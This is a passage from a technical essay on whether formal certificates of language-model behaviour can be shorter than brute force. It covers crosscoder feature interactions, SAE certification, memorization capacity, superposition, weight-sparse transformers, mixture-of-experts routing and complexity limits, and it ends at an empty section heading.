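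Computing the new error for every token would mean running every layer on every token, as brute force does. The proof avoids this by assuming that features don't affect each other, so that a layer's response to several features is the sum of its responses to each one. Its cases can then be features instead of tokens, and each feature's effect has to be computed only once, however many tokens contain it. The proof also has to bound how far the model departs from this assumption.

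A ReLU's output often differs from what its strongest feature alone would give. Suppose one feature contributes 3 to a ReLU's input, and two others contribute −1 and 0.5. The ReLU outputs 2.5, but the strongest feature alone would give 3. The proof uses only this dominant feature to approximate the output, and adds up the sizes of the other contributions to bound the error. Here the bound is 1.5, although the true error is 0.5. The paper's interaction measure splits this bound by pairs of features. For a dominant feature i and another feature j, it is the size of j's contribution to the ReLU's input, multiplied by how strongly the ReLU affects the layer's output.

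Filan asked why the proof should look at pairs of features rather than larger groups. Gross answered that larger groups give tighter bounds, and that one could also skip pairs and add up a separate error for each feature. But with 100 active features, each would then have 99 error terms, all as large as if the other 99 features were dominant. Pairs are the smallest groups that let a proof use the fact that one feature is the strongest.

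### One layer and the whole model

In an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant feature supplies an average of only 30% of the total size of the contributions to a nonlinear unit. The other 70% counts as possible error. The researchers therefore trained new crosscoders with a penalty on contributions from features that aren't dominant:

| Dominant feature's share | Rise in reconstruction error | Other contributions relative to the dominant one |
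|---|---|---|
| 30% (no penalty) | none | 2.3 |
| 60% | almost none | 0.67 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.25 |
| 92% | 25% | 0.09 |

*Interactions between crosscoder features* reports a non-vacuous bound for a single layer of nonlinear units. It supports this with the concentration of contributions in the table, rather than a proven figure for the model's loss. The researchers state that they cannot get a non-vacuous bound for the full model.

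One reason is that the allowances compound from layer to layer, as structureless noise does. The crosscoder also approximates later layers less accurately. When the researchers replaced the model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction, it recovered over 90% of the lost performance in the first layer but only 13% in the last.

The proof is also unfinished. The researchers can split attention scores into terms for pairs of features, one at the attending token and one at the token it attends to. In their examples, only a few pairs matter much. But they haven't bounded the effect of the information that attention then copies, or worked out how to handle normalization, though they suggest training networks without it.

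In the second layer, keeping only the dominant feature at each unit preserved 63% of what the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10% for a crosscoder trained without the penalty. A stronger penalty raised the share from 63% to 80%, but the full reconstruction then recovered only half as much as it did without the penalty.

Some networks may not allow this concentration. In a modular addition network, reconstruction broke down once the dominant feature's share passed 60%. Each unit there needs at least two features, the sine and the cosine of an angle. A short proof about such a network has to handle the two together, as Yip and colleagues did with their integral.

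The trade-off between concentration and reconstruction error looks much the same across the Pythia family of language models, from 14 million to 1 billion parameters. That range is a factor of about 70, though the paper describes it as three orders of magnitude. The result suggests that the allowance at a single layer need not grow with the model, but larger models usually have more layers to carry it through.

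### When features are cheaper than tokens

Gross estimates that bounding the interactions takes about F² forward passes for a dictionary of F features, where a forward pass is one run of the network for one token, or about 2P FLOPs. Brute force takes N forward passes for N tokens, so this part of the proof is shorter only if F is below √N. For 10¹³ tokens, the break-even point is about 3.2 million features. The TinyStories crosscoder has 1,536 features, so bounding its interactions would take about 2.4 million forward passes. Brute force on the 2.1 million stories would take about 420 million, assuming 200 tokens per story.

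The proof also does some work on every token. The most expensive step is turning the decoded activations into a score for each of the V possible next tokens, which takes about 2dV FLOPs at width d. The total length is therefore about 2PF² + 2dVN, and

compression ratio ≈ 1 / (F²/N + dV/P)

The ratio can't exceed P/(dV), where d is the network's width and V is its vocabulary size, however small the dictionary is. This limit is about 19 for GPT-2 (width 1,600) and about 280 for GPT-3 (width 12,288). For GPT-3 and 10¹³ tokens, a ratio of 280 would give a relative length of 0.90, much worse than the roughly one half of an ideal proof of length P + N. For TinyStories-Instruct-33M with a vocabulary of GPT-2's size, computing the scores takes more work than the rest of the network, so the proof would save less than half the computation.

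One can raise the limit by computing each feature's effect on all V scores once and then, for each token, adding up the effects of its active features. With 100 active features per token, the limit becomes about 300 for GPT-2 and 35,000 for GPT-3. But to get near 35,000, F²/N would have to be as small as the new data term. With 10¹³ tokens, this means fewer than about 17,000 features, not many more than GPT-3's width.

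The proof may require less computation than F² full forward passes. The interaction measure in the 2026 paper uses one number for each feature at each nonlinear unit, and about F passes are enough to compute them all. Comparing two features then takes one operation per unit. A standard transformer has about P/(3d) such units, so each comparison takes about 6d times less work than a full pass. At GPT-3's width, this would raise the break-even point by a factor of about 270. The shortcut adds up the absolute values of errors, so its bounds are looser, and it doesn't cover attention.

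The published measurements also correspond to a longer proof than the one Gross described. The researchers choose the dominant feature separately for every token and every unit, while the F² estimate depends on one bound for all tokens. A single bound would be looser than the figures in the table, because it would have to allow for each feature at its strongest. *Interactions between crosscoder features* suggests that a compact proof might allow separate choices by exploiting regularities in which feature dominates, but does not do this.

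### If the dictionary grows with the model

Whether the method gets better or worse with scale depends on how fast F has to grow. The table shows how N/F², the limit set by the interactions, changes when the parameter count rises tenfold.

| Growth of the dictionary | Data also grow tenfold | Data stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| No growth | 10 times higher | No change |
| In proportion to P^(1/3) | 2.2 times higher | 4.6 times lower |
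| In proportion to P^(1/2) | No change | 10 times lower |
| In proportion to P | 10 times lower | 100 times lower |

The second row describes a dictionary that stays a fixed multiple of the model's width while width and depth grow together. If developers scale data with parameters, the method improves as long as F grows more slowly than the square root of P. If they enlarge the model but not the dataset, any growth in F makes this limit worse. The other limit, P/(dV), rises with width and depth as long as the vocabulary stays fixed.

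The ratio of dictionary size to model width follows no single pattern in existing SAEs. Among those Ladner and Althoff tested, it is 32 for the smallest GPT-2, 64 for Llama 3.2 1B and 7 for Gemma 2 2B. Developers chose these sizes, so we can't infer from them how many features a proof would need.

N/F² depends heavily on how many features the layers share. The Llama SAEs have 131,072 features for each layer. A crosscoder with that many features in total would have an N/F² of about 580 for 10¹³ tokens. If the model's 16 layers shared no features, the crosscoder would need about 2.1 million features, and N/F² would fall to 2.3.

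A larger dictionary can also avoid interactions. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou et al., 2026) points out that ordinary SAEs can't distinguish the concept "Starbucks", composed of "star" and "coffee", from the two merely occurring together in a text. SAEs therefore tend to give compound concepts their own features. For a proof, a "Starbucks" feature would remove one interaction but add an entry to compare with all the others. If a dictionary of 100,000 features gained a new feature for 1% of its pairs, it would have 50 million more features, far above the break-even point of 3.2 million.

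How people train dictionaries matters too. Fillingham et al. (2025) introduced SCALAR, a benchmark that measures how sparsely features in different layers interact. They note that training an SAE separately on each layer doesn't encourage sparse connections, so one feature may needlessly affect many later ones. A proof would have to bound all of these effects.

### What triples would add

Gross told Filan that where three or four features interact, a proof could treat them as a group, though this would make it longer. Treating every triple this way would take about F³ forward passes, so the break-even point for 10¹³ tokens would fall from 3.2 million features to about 21,500. For groups of four, it would be about 1,800.

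Using triples only where they matter could take much less computation. If each of 131,072 features formed triples with only 100 others, there would be at most about 200 million triples, compared with 17 billion ordered pairs. The proof could cover the remaining interactions with the cruder pairwise allowance.

The most thorough option is to consider every combination of the features that are active together. This is necessary to compute Shapley-Taylor interaction indices exactly, a standard way to divide a joint effect among single features and groups. With 20 active features, there are about a million combinations for each unit. The researchers estimated the indices by sampling and found that they broadly agree with the simpler measure. For proofs, they propose a compromise, which is to consider every combination of only the few largest contributions at each unit and count the rest as error.

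### Certified errors in larger models

Ladner and Althoff tested two kinds of stand-in for parts of a model, SAEs and transcoders, in five models with 124 million to 2.6 billion parameters. A transcoder uses sparse features to reproduce the output of a layer of nonlinear units from its input. Their certificates cover a box, a range of values for each activation. A stand-in is δ-equivalent to the original if no output number differs by more than δ anywhere in the box. A crosscoder proof must also bound the error at each layer, but only on the tokens in its dataset.

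The main theorem gives an algorithm that certifies a valid δ in time proportional to d²F. A standard verifier tracks each feature's error separately, which takes time proportional to dF². The algorithm is faster because an SAE or transcoder has only one nonlinear step between two matrices. It replaces that step with a straight line plus an error range, then multiplies everything into a single d-by-d matrix. This reduces the time by a factor of F/d, which is 32 for GPT-2 and 64 for Llama. Lean, a proof assistant, checked the steps that the algorithm adds to the standard verifier.

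On GPT-2, the d²F work for one token is about 2,000 times the number of weights in a layer, so for claims about individual recorded tokens, these certificates are far longer than brute force. They can save computation only when each box covers a very large number of relevant inputs. In the experiments, Ladner and Althoff built each box by running the model on paraphrases of a sentence and recording the activations at one word. They had already enumerated those paraphrases, so the certificate adds the points between them.

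Larger boxes make the bounds looser. These are the medians for the SAE at layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B, where "undecided" features are those that may or may not be active depending on the point in the box:

| Paraphrase | Undecided features | Largest difference found by attack | Certified bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One synonym | 5,336 | 0.055 | 0.225 | 4 |
| Synonyms for all earlier content words | 100,559 | 0.097 | 0.727 | 7 |
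| Whole sentence reworded | 131,037 | 0.187 | 1.935 | 10 |

The true worst case lies between the attack's result and the certified bound. With a reworded sentence, nearly all of the 131,072 features are undecided, so the sparsity that makes features attractive as cases is almost gone. The same problem appears in GPT-2 at layer 6, where about 74 of the SAE's 24,576 features are active on the original sentence, but about 8,400 could be active somewhere in the box. The number of possible pairs rises from under 3,000 to about 36 million. A crosscoder proof benefits from sparsity because it covers only recorded tokens, and it would lose much of this benefit if it also had to cover the neighborhoods of those tokens.

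In all five models, the gap between the model and its stand-in widens in later layers. In GPT-2, the differences found by attacks grow along with the certified bounds, so the gap isn't just a product of loose proofs. It is harder to tell how the gap depends on model size. The bounds are looser for the larger models than for GPT-2, but the larger models' SAEs also use nonlinear functions that are harder to bound.

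Training can tighten the bounds. When Ladner and Althoff retrained the layer-6 SAE to make it easier to verify, the certified bound fell by about 90%. On the original sentence, the retrained SAE had about 14 active features instead of 74, but it reconstructed the sentence slightly less well.

They have not yet certified a whole model. They propose to verify each block separately and then check that every output the block could produce fits inside the next block's box. The work would grow only in proportion to depth, but the boxes would have to be larger, by a factor of about five at layer 6 of GPT-2. In a separate test at that layer, widening the box fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.5 in each direction, raised the certified bound from about 320 to 51,000. Even for the retrained SAE, the bound rose from about 95 to 18,000.

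## Whether larger networks are more regular inside

The length of a crosscoder proof depends on how many features a larger model has and how many of them interact. More generally, a certificate stays short as networks grow only if the added computation follows patterns that the proof can use. Existing certificates cover too few network sizes to show whether it does, so the evidence comes from studies of properties other than proof length, namely how much networks memorize, how well their weights compress and how tightly they pack their features.

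### Stored facts and interacting parts

Some of what a network learns has no pattern. In a phone book, for example, knowing one person's number doesn't help you predict the next. A lookup table with M unrelated entries can't be compressed, but it is easy to check. A proof can go through the entries one at a time, so its length grows in proportion to M.

Now suppose that a network has M components, each of which can be on or off, and that they all affect the same output. If no known pattern limits how they combine, a proof may have to check every pair or, at worst, every combination:

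| M | Entries in a lookup table | Pairs of components | Combinations of components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 1,024 |
| 100 | 100 | 4,950 | 2¹⁰⁰ |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 499,500 | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ |

Doubling the number of entries doubles the proof, so a network could hold a huge number of unrelated facts and still have a proof about the size of the model. Interactions grow faster. When the number of components doubles, the number of pairs roughly quadruples and the number of combinations is squared, so even a few hundred components that interact without a pattern could make a proof of that size impossible.

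This assumes that the proof can check an entry without running the whole network. If each fact has a few weights of its own, reading all the weights once is enough. If every fact is spread across all P weights, checking one fact takes a full run, so the total work grows as P² when the number of facts is proportional to P. Facts that share weights can also interfere with each other, and the proof then has to account for that interference.

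### How much a network can memorize

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on random sequences to measure how much patternless content they could store. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 704 bits, and no sequence helped to predict another. The researchers measured memorization as the number of bits the trained network saved in encoding the data. As they enlarged the dataset, the total memorized by each network rose and then leveled off.

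It leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter for networks with 100,000 to 20 million parameters. The figure varied between about 2.9 and 3.9 across 16 combinations of width and depth, with no consistent trend in either. Storing each weight with twice as many bits raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8.

The constant evidently depends on the setup. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for made-up facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 for random labels. In each case the total number of bits grows linearly with the number of parameters, so the number of unrelated facts that a proof might have to check grows no faster than the model.

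The length of a proof can depend heavily on how it checks those facts. For example, Morris and colleagues trained a network with 6.86 million parameters that can store about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 random sequences, or 2.3 million tokens. A proof that read each weight and each token once would take around 9 million steps, while running the network on every sequence would take about 31 trillion FLOPs. The experiments measure how much the network stores, but they don't show whether its weights are organized in a way that would allow the shorter proof.

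A network with limited capacity benefits from using the patterns in real text. Morris and colleagues found that networks trained on text began to generalize once the dataset exceeded their capacity. One theory they mention is that a network has to share information between items once it can no longer memorize each one separately. They give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on about 7 terabytes of text. If the model can store 3.6 bits per parameter, the text is about 2,000 times its capacity.

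This pressure doesn't necessarily increase with size. DeepSeek-AI's V4-Pro is much larger than V4-Flash but was trained on almost the same amount of text. If the figure of 3.6 bits applied to them, V4-Flash would have room for about 0.03 bits per training token and V4-Pro for about 0.17. Both models would be far too small to store the text, but the larger one would have more room for exceptions. The figure comes from much smaller networks that use all their weights on every token, so it may not carry over to mixture-of-experts models like these.

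### Whether larger models' weights compress better

If larger networks were more regular, their weights might have shorter descriptions relative to their size. Research on generalization bounds, which limit how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data, offers some evidence about this. One kind of bound relies on compression. A model with a short description can't have absorbed many accidental details of a large dataset, so most of its performance should carry over to new data.

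Lotfi and colleagues produced the first non-vacuous bounds of this kind for large language models in 2024. They treated each document as one data point, and because models have far more parameters than training documents, they had to compress the weights more than a hundredfold. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, point out that this much compression severely degrades the model's performance. Lotfi and colleagues later treated each token as a data point, which gave them many more data points, and Finzi and colleagues derived tighter bounds from that approach.

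They applied it to the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, using versions saved when each model had seen about 20 tokens per parameter. They rounded the weights to 4 bits each. The largest model failed to round properly, so they left it out. Their bound has the form

loss on new tokens ≤ training loss + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + rounding loss

Here V is the vocabulary size, and Σ measures how much the loss on each token varies around the value the model predicts. C is the size of the compressed model per training token, which is about (P/N) · b · ln 2 for P parameters, b bits per parameter and N tokens. The bound applies to a slightly altered model, with rounded weights and a small probability assigned to every token.

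With 4 bits per parameter, 20 tokens per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000, C is about 0.14. The term C ln V is then about 1.5 nats and √(2C) is about 0.5 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Random guessing gives a loss of about 11 nats, so the bound is informative.

These two terms make up most of the gap between the training loss and the bound, and neither changes with scale. The improvement comes from the other terms, because in larger models the training loss is lower, the loss varies less from token to token, and rounding does less damage. Finzi and colleagues explain the last effect by the shape of the loss around the trained weights. If only a small share of possible changes to the weights affect the loss much, most rounding errors do little harm.

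That is a modest sign of regularity, but it concerns average loss on ordinary data. A certificate would have to rule out a large effect from rounding errors on every input it covers. Rounding shortens the description of the weights but not the proof, because a 4-bit weight takes part in as many multiplications as a 16-bit one.

A second estimate in the paper gives a stronger trend. It considers a sender and a receiver who start with identical untrained networks. The sender transmits the training data one token at a time, using the current network's predictions to save bits, and both sides then train on that token. At the end, the receiver has the data and the trained network. The total number of bits sent, minus the bits needed to send the same data using the trained network, is an approximate upper limit on the information in that network's weights. This difference is the area between the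 loss curve and the final loss.

For the Pythia models, Finzi and colleagues find that this limit grows roughly as P^0.5, with an uncertainty of 0.1 in the exponent. It exceeds 4 bits per parameter for all the models they measured, but the fitted curve falls below that at around 20 or 30 billion parameters. At a trillion parameters, the curve would give about 0.6 bits per parameter. That is a long extrapolation, and changing the exponent by 0.1 would change the result a lot.

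This estimate is compatible with capacity that grows linearly. Morris and colleagues measured how much random data a network can hold, whereas the estimate concerns how much a network learns from text when data and parameters grow together. Larger networks might leave more of their capacity unused.

However, the short description is of little use to a proof. Recovering the weights from it requires repeating the training, which takes about 6PN FLOPs. The brute-force proof, which runs the finished model on the same data, takes only 2PN, a third as many. A certificate could include the weights directly, but then their short description doesn't make it any shorter.

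### How tightly features are packed

Networks often represent more features than they have dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions, which is called superposition. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied how this overlap changes with width. They trained a toy network to compress a long list of features into d numbers and then recover the list. By changing a training setting, they could make the network keep only the most common features or represent nearly all of them with some overlap.

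When the network represented nearly all the features, its error usually fell in proportion to 1/d. This matches the typical squared overlap between directions, which is also about 1/d. Liu and colleagues then looked at the last matrix of real language models, in which each token in the vocabulary has its own direction. In four model families, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the average squared overlap was also roughly proportional to 1/d.

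This could make proofs tighter in wider models. Suppose that a proof reads the strength of one feature while 20 others are active, all equally strong, and that each overlaps with it by 1/√d:

| Width | Typical interference | Worst-case interference |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| 1,600 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| 12,288 | 0.04 | 0.18 |

In the worst case, all 20 overlaps push in the same direction. At a width of 768, they could nearly hide the feature, but at 12,288 they could change its apparent strength by only 18%. The worst case is √20, or about 4.5, times the typical case at any width. For structureless noise, this factor grew with width because the proof added up d errors, while here it adds up only one for each other active feature. If the number of active features grew as fast as √d, the worst case would no longer improve with width.

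The measured overlaps are averages, though, and a proof needs the largest overlap. Checking every pair of GPT-3's tokens would take about 3 × 10¹³ FLOPs, or around 180 per parameter, which is few enough to include in a proof. But the last matrix is only one part of the network, and its tokens are easy to list. The features inside the network are harder to identify, and there may be many more of them.

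In d dimensions, at most about d²/2 directions can all overlap by the same small amount, or about 75 million for GPT-3. Liu and colleagues infer that parameter counts (P) in the Chinchilla series of models grew as d^2.52. If networks had as many features as there can be such directions, the number of features would grow as P^0.79. When data and parameters grow together, the crosscoder method keeps up only if the number of features grows no faster than the square root of P. At P^0.79, a tenfold increase in both data and parameters would lower the limit that feature interactions place on the compression ratio by a factor of about four.

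No evidence shows that larger networks use their extra capacity to represent more features. Liu and colleagues treated tokens as features, and the vocabulary doesn't have to grow with the model. The sizes of sparse autoencoders don't settle the question either, because researchers choose them. A more useful test would hold the unexplained error fixed and count the features needed for models of different sizes. The crosscoder study's results for the Pythia family are mildly encouraging, but the study didn't measure this. Even if the number of features stayed constant, their interactions might still be hard to bound.

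Training also pushes toward overlap between features. Among toy networks of the same width, those with more superposition had lower loss, and Liu and colleagues suggest encouraging it so that smaller models can match larger ones. They also observe that developers going from 70 billion to 700 billion parameters seem to add mainly depth. Extra layers would give a proof more places for errors to build up without giving the features more dimensions.

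### Training with mostly zero weights

Developers could instead train networks to be regular. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with models trained on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

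The researchers tested the sparse models on 20 simple choices between two continuations, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as many units as possible while keeping the loss below a target. The remaining circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary, dense models with the same training loss.

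The quotation-mark circuit has 9 connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head then finds the mark and copies its type to the place where the quotation has to close. The main components of this circuit have 41 connections in total, so a proof about it would have to bound the effect of the other 32. In a dense model with a width of 2,000, a single unit can have 4,000 connections.

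Having few connections would help with structureless noise. If each unit in a ten-layer network adds up errors from 2,048 inputs, a proof that ignores the signs of the errors overstates the final error by a factor of about 2⁵⁵, according to the rough formula for independent errors. If only 2 of each unit's 2,048 weights are nonzero, the factor is about 32. The calculation is idealized, and real units don't all have the same number of connections, but it suggests that sparse weights could help more by tightening a bound than by reducing the number of weights a proof reads.

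When Gao and colleagues made a model wider without adding nonzero weights, its loss fell and its circuits became smaller. Each unit then has fewer connections, and there are more places training can put them. Adding nonzero weights at a fixed width improves the model but makes its circuits larger. The researchers have had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

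Circuit size is more closely related to proof length than the other measurements here, because it counts parts that a proof would have to handle. But the researchers chose the tasks by hand and tested the circuits by setting all other units to their average values. A proof would have to allow for the worst values those units could take on all the inputs it covers. It would also have to cover everything else the model does, and more complicated tasks have messier circuits. In a circuit that counts nested brackets, 6 components have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and components the researchers left out of their description account for another 1,217.

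The bracket circuit also shows why the choice of inputs matters. It averages a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text, so the signal weakens as the text gets longer. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the model would close nested lists incorrectly if they were long enough. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. A proof could therefore establish the model's accuracy on short lists, but not the same accuracy on long ones, because the model doesn't achieve it.

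*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) looks at single weights instead of circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models have an understandable role, far more than in dense models. The zero weights need no explanation. Having understandable weights would make it easier to find the ideas behind a proof, but explaining each weight doesn't establish a bound on their combined effect.

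Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to reach the frontier. The extra compute also complicates the comparison with brute force. If a sparse model takes 100 times as much computation to run, its brute-force proof is 100 times as long, so the compression ratio can improve without the certificate getting any shorter. It would be fairer to compare the lengths of certificates for a sparse and a dense model that do the same task equally well.

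One possible workaround is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with small translators between their layers. Gao and colleagues used this method to change a dense model's behavior by editing an understandable unit in the sparse one. A certificate for the dense model would also need a bound on the translation error at every layer, which would bring back the problem of compounding errors. The researchers acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case no training method would produce small circuits without losing the capability.

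### Suppressing the noise that does nothing

A milder change is to fine-tune an ordinary network to shrink the leftover parts that do nothing useful. Gross told Filan that he was advising projects that try this, but he reported no results.

The attention table in Max-of-k suggests that slightly shrinking the entries of the leftover matrices could make the bounds much tighter. The table's noise is the product of four of these matrices, so halving their entries would make it 16 times smaller. The bound from row differences would fall from 97 to about 6. Since raising a number by 1 changes its attention score by about 7, the proof could then establish that a number gets less attention than one just above it, instead of needing a gap of 14. The crudest bound would fall from 2,732 to about 171, which is still useless, but shrinking the entries to a fifth of their original size would reduce it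 to about 4.

Small reductions in noise would therefore multiply across layers, just as small errors do. In a deeper network, fine-tuning might offset much of the growth in the bound by shrinking the noise only slightly at each layer. This works only for noise the network doesn't need, which excludes the interference between useful features.

Retraining has already made SAEs and crosscoders easier to bound, but the language model stayed the same in both cases. Changing the model without making it less capable would probably be harder, because its weights have to do many things at once.

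Gross thinks developers might accept such changes where the stakes are extremely high. He told Filan that without them, he doesn't expect proofs about deployed models to do more than run the model and merge a few nearly identical inputs.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models already use only some of their weights on each token. In each layer, a component called a router scores the alternative blocks, or experts, and picks the highest-scoring ones. Gross expects this to make proofs easier. He told Filan that a proof about DeepSeek-V3, which has 600 to 700 billion parameters, should start at a length comparable to that of a proof about a model with about 40 billion.

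This is a claim about absolute length. Brute force also skips the experts that don't run, so the proof doesn't get shorter relative to brute force, and it becomes longer by comparison if it has to cover every expert.

Routing also creates new cases. Suppose a layer has 256 experts and runs 8 of them on each token. There are about 400 trillion ways to choose 8 from 256, or roughly 2⁴⁹. Across 60 such layers, a token could in principle take any of about 2²⁹⁰⁰ routes.

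The choice of experts adds relatively little to the number of cases a proof might have to cover. If each expert has 1,000 ReLUs, the 8 that run have 8,000 in total, with up to 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible on-off patterns. Choosing the experts adds only 49 to the exponent, less than 1%. Because the layer adds up its experts' outputs, a proof could also bound each expert separately and combine the results. That would take 256 calculations instead of 400 trillion, but the bound would be looser because it would ignore which experts run together.

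The more serious difficulty arises when two experts have nearly the same score. Suppose the router gives the eighth-ranked expert a score of 0.31 and the ninth 0.30, and the proof has established these scores only to within 0.02. The proof then doesn't establish which of the two runs, and swapping one for the other can change the result by the whole difference between their outputs, however small the error in the scores. A ReLU near its switching point causes much less trouble, because an error of 0.02 in its input changes its output by at most 0.02.

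The proof then has to check both possibilities or allow for the worse one. If any two of four experts could fill the last two places in each layer, there are 6 possible choices per layer and about 2¹⁵⁵ combinations over 60 layers. Allowing for the worst choice at each layer avoids this growth in cases but adds a large error that later layers can magnify and that can make their routing uncertain too.

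For claims about a finite dataset, the certificate could record which experts ran on each token. It would still have to show that the router makes those choices, which is easy if the router scores the chosen experts well above the others and the proof's error is small. For claims about all possible inputs, the certificate would need a short argument about which groups of inputs go to which experts. Such an argument is more plausible if each expert has a clear specialty, and less so if the router splits similar inputs between experts for no apparent reason.

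Gao and colleagues suggest that using only some experts at a time could encourage networks to keep different computations separate, and that it might combine well with sparse weights. Researchers could check part of this without writing a proof, by measuring the gap in score between the last expert chosen and the first one rejected on a large sample of text. If the gap is often tiny, even a small error in the proof would leave it unclear which experts are chosen, and much of the benefit Gross expects would be lost.

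## From toy tasks to frontier models

The formulas for proof length in Max-of-k depend only on the vocabulary size V, the input length n and the width d, so we can easily calculate them for a frontier model. The results are a poor guide to what a real certificate would require, but they show that a proof can be far shorter than enumeration and still be too long to run.

### The toy formulas at frontier size

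With V = 200,000 and n = 1,000,000, roughly the scale of the largest current vocabularies and context lengths, the cubic proof would take about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOPs, because its length grows as V³n². As of September 2025, the largest published estimate of the compute used to train a model was about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, for xAI's Grok 4. The proof would take about 16 times as much. But enumeration would take about 2^(17.6 million) FLOPs, so the cubic proof still looks very short by relative length, at 0.000005.

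The sub-cubic proofs are much shorter. Their length grows as V²n² + V²d. At GPT-3's width, the first term is about 4 × 10²², or about 13% of the compute used to train GPT-3, and the second is negligible. But these formulas leave out constant factors. In the published experiments, the actual FLOP counts are about 5 to 20 times what the formulas give, so a sub-cubic proof at this size might take about as much compute as training GPT-3, or somewhat more.

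The factor n² also looks avoidable. One n comes from the number of copies of the third number, and the other from adding up attention over all positions in each case. In a one-layer network, the attention a position gets is a factor for its number times a factor for its place in the sequence, so a proof could compute running totals of the place factors once and look them up afterwards. This would probably reduce the cubic proof to V³n, or about 8 × 10²¹ FLOPs, a millionth of the original figure. The proof would be feasible at frontier size only with this saving, which was unnecessary at k = 4.

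These results are for one layer with one attention head, and they can't be extended to deeper models by multiplying by the number of layers. In Max-of-k, attention reads positions that each hold one of V tokens, so tables with V rows cover every case. From the second layer on, what a position holds depends on all the tokens up to that point. Position i can then hold up to Vⁱ different values, so tables with V rows may no longer be enough.

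### Four points and many curves

The length formulas also leave out how much the proof would guarantee. With a vocabulary of 64, the cubic proof's average bound falls from 95.3% at k = 4 to 88.4% at k = 20, with only two measurements in between. Here is what a least-squares fit to these four points gives for four simple curves, each with two adjustable constants, a and c:

| Curve for the bound | Largest miss, in percentage points | Bound at k = 1,000 | Bound at k = 1,000,000 |
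|---|---|---|---|
| a + c/√k | 0.5 | 84% | 83% |
| a · k^(−c) | 0.2 | 74% | 54% |
| a − c · ln k | 0.2 | 72% | 43% |
| 1 − a · k^c | 0.4 | vacuous | vacuous |

All four curves pass within half a percentage point of every average, while the bounds for individual networks at k = 20 have a standard deviation of 4 points. The two middle curves fit slightly better, but that is a weak reason to trust them for inputs fifty times as long as the longest anyone has tested.

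Even short extrapolations can fail. The logarithmic curve fitted to the first three cubic bounds predicts 88.5% at k = 20, which is almost exactly right. The same curve fitted to the first three bounds from the best sub-cubic proof predicts 65%, but the actual figure is 56%.

At k = 1,000, the cubic proof's bound for a given network would probably be close to 0% or close to 100%, which suggests that no smooth curve is right. Nearly every random sequence of that length contains each of the 64 numbers about 16 times. The proof has to check what happens when a single smaller number replaces all the others, for example 16 copies of 63 against 984 copies of 62. For the 63s to get half the attention, each would have to attract about 60 times as much as a 62, compared with 3.4 times in the networks trained at k = 4. A network well below that ratio would fail the check on nearly every sequence, and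 one well above it would pass on nearly every sequence.

The task also gets easier as the input gets longer. At k = 1,000, the largest number is 63 in all but about one in 7 million random sequences. A network could be almost perfectly accurate by always answering 63, and a proof could certify this by showing that 63 gets the highest score whatever the network attends to. The frontier sizes have a similar problem, because 99.3% of random sequences would contain the largest number in the vocabulary. To keep the task interesting, the vocabulary would have to grow faster than the input length, but only one of the published comparisons changes the vocabulary at all.

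### Prompts that contain programs

A Max-of-k network performs the same task on every input, but a language model can follow instructions, so one part of a prompt can determine what the model does with the rest. This makes some claims about all prompts as hard to prove as difficult theorems in mathematics.

Suppose a prompt lists conditions on 300 yes-or-no variables, such as "x₁ or not-x₂ or x₃", then gives a value for each variable and asks whether all the conditions hold. Suppose the model always answers correctly. For a particular list, the claim that the model never answers yes covers 2³⁰⁰ prompts, one for each choice of values, and it is true exactly when no choice satisfies every condition. A certificate for this claim would therefore prove that the conditions can't all be satisfied, just as a certificate for a ReLU network with a puzzle built into its weights would prove that the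 puzzle has no solution.

Each puzzle there needed its own network, whereas here the weights stay fixed and a single model yields a hard claim for every hard puzzle that fits in its context. If every true claim of this kind had a certificate of length polynomial in the size of the model and the prompt, NP would again equal coNP. Making the model's internals more regular wouldn't help, because the difficulty comes from the puzzle. A more capable model would add to the problem, since it could reliably evaluate longer lists.

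The same thing could happen in ordinary use. Suppose a company's fixed instructions tell a model to unlock an account only if the user supplies two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is N, a number with 600 digits. Proving that no user can ever get the model to unlock the account would include proving that N is prime. Mathematicians know short proofs that numbers are prime, so the certificate might be short, but it would need both number theory and an argument that the model multiplies correctly. If the instructions instead required the user to satisfy a list of conditions that has no solution, the certificate would have to prove that no solution exists, and nobody knows a method that always gives a short proof of this.

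Averages over such prompts can also be hard to compute. The exact share of the 2³⁰⁰ prompts that get a yes is the number of solutions divided by 2³⁰⁰, and computer scientists believe that counting solutions is harder than finding one. A certificate that gives only a loose upper bound on the share can avoid the exact count.

The argument has limits. A real model makes mistakes on long lists, and if it wrongly outputs "yes" even once, the claim is false and no certificate can exist. The argument also concerns how proof length grows over a whole family of puzzles, so a particular puzzle may still have a short certificate.

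### Whether any input produces a given output

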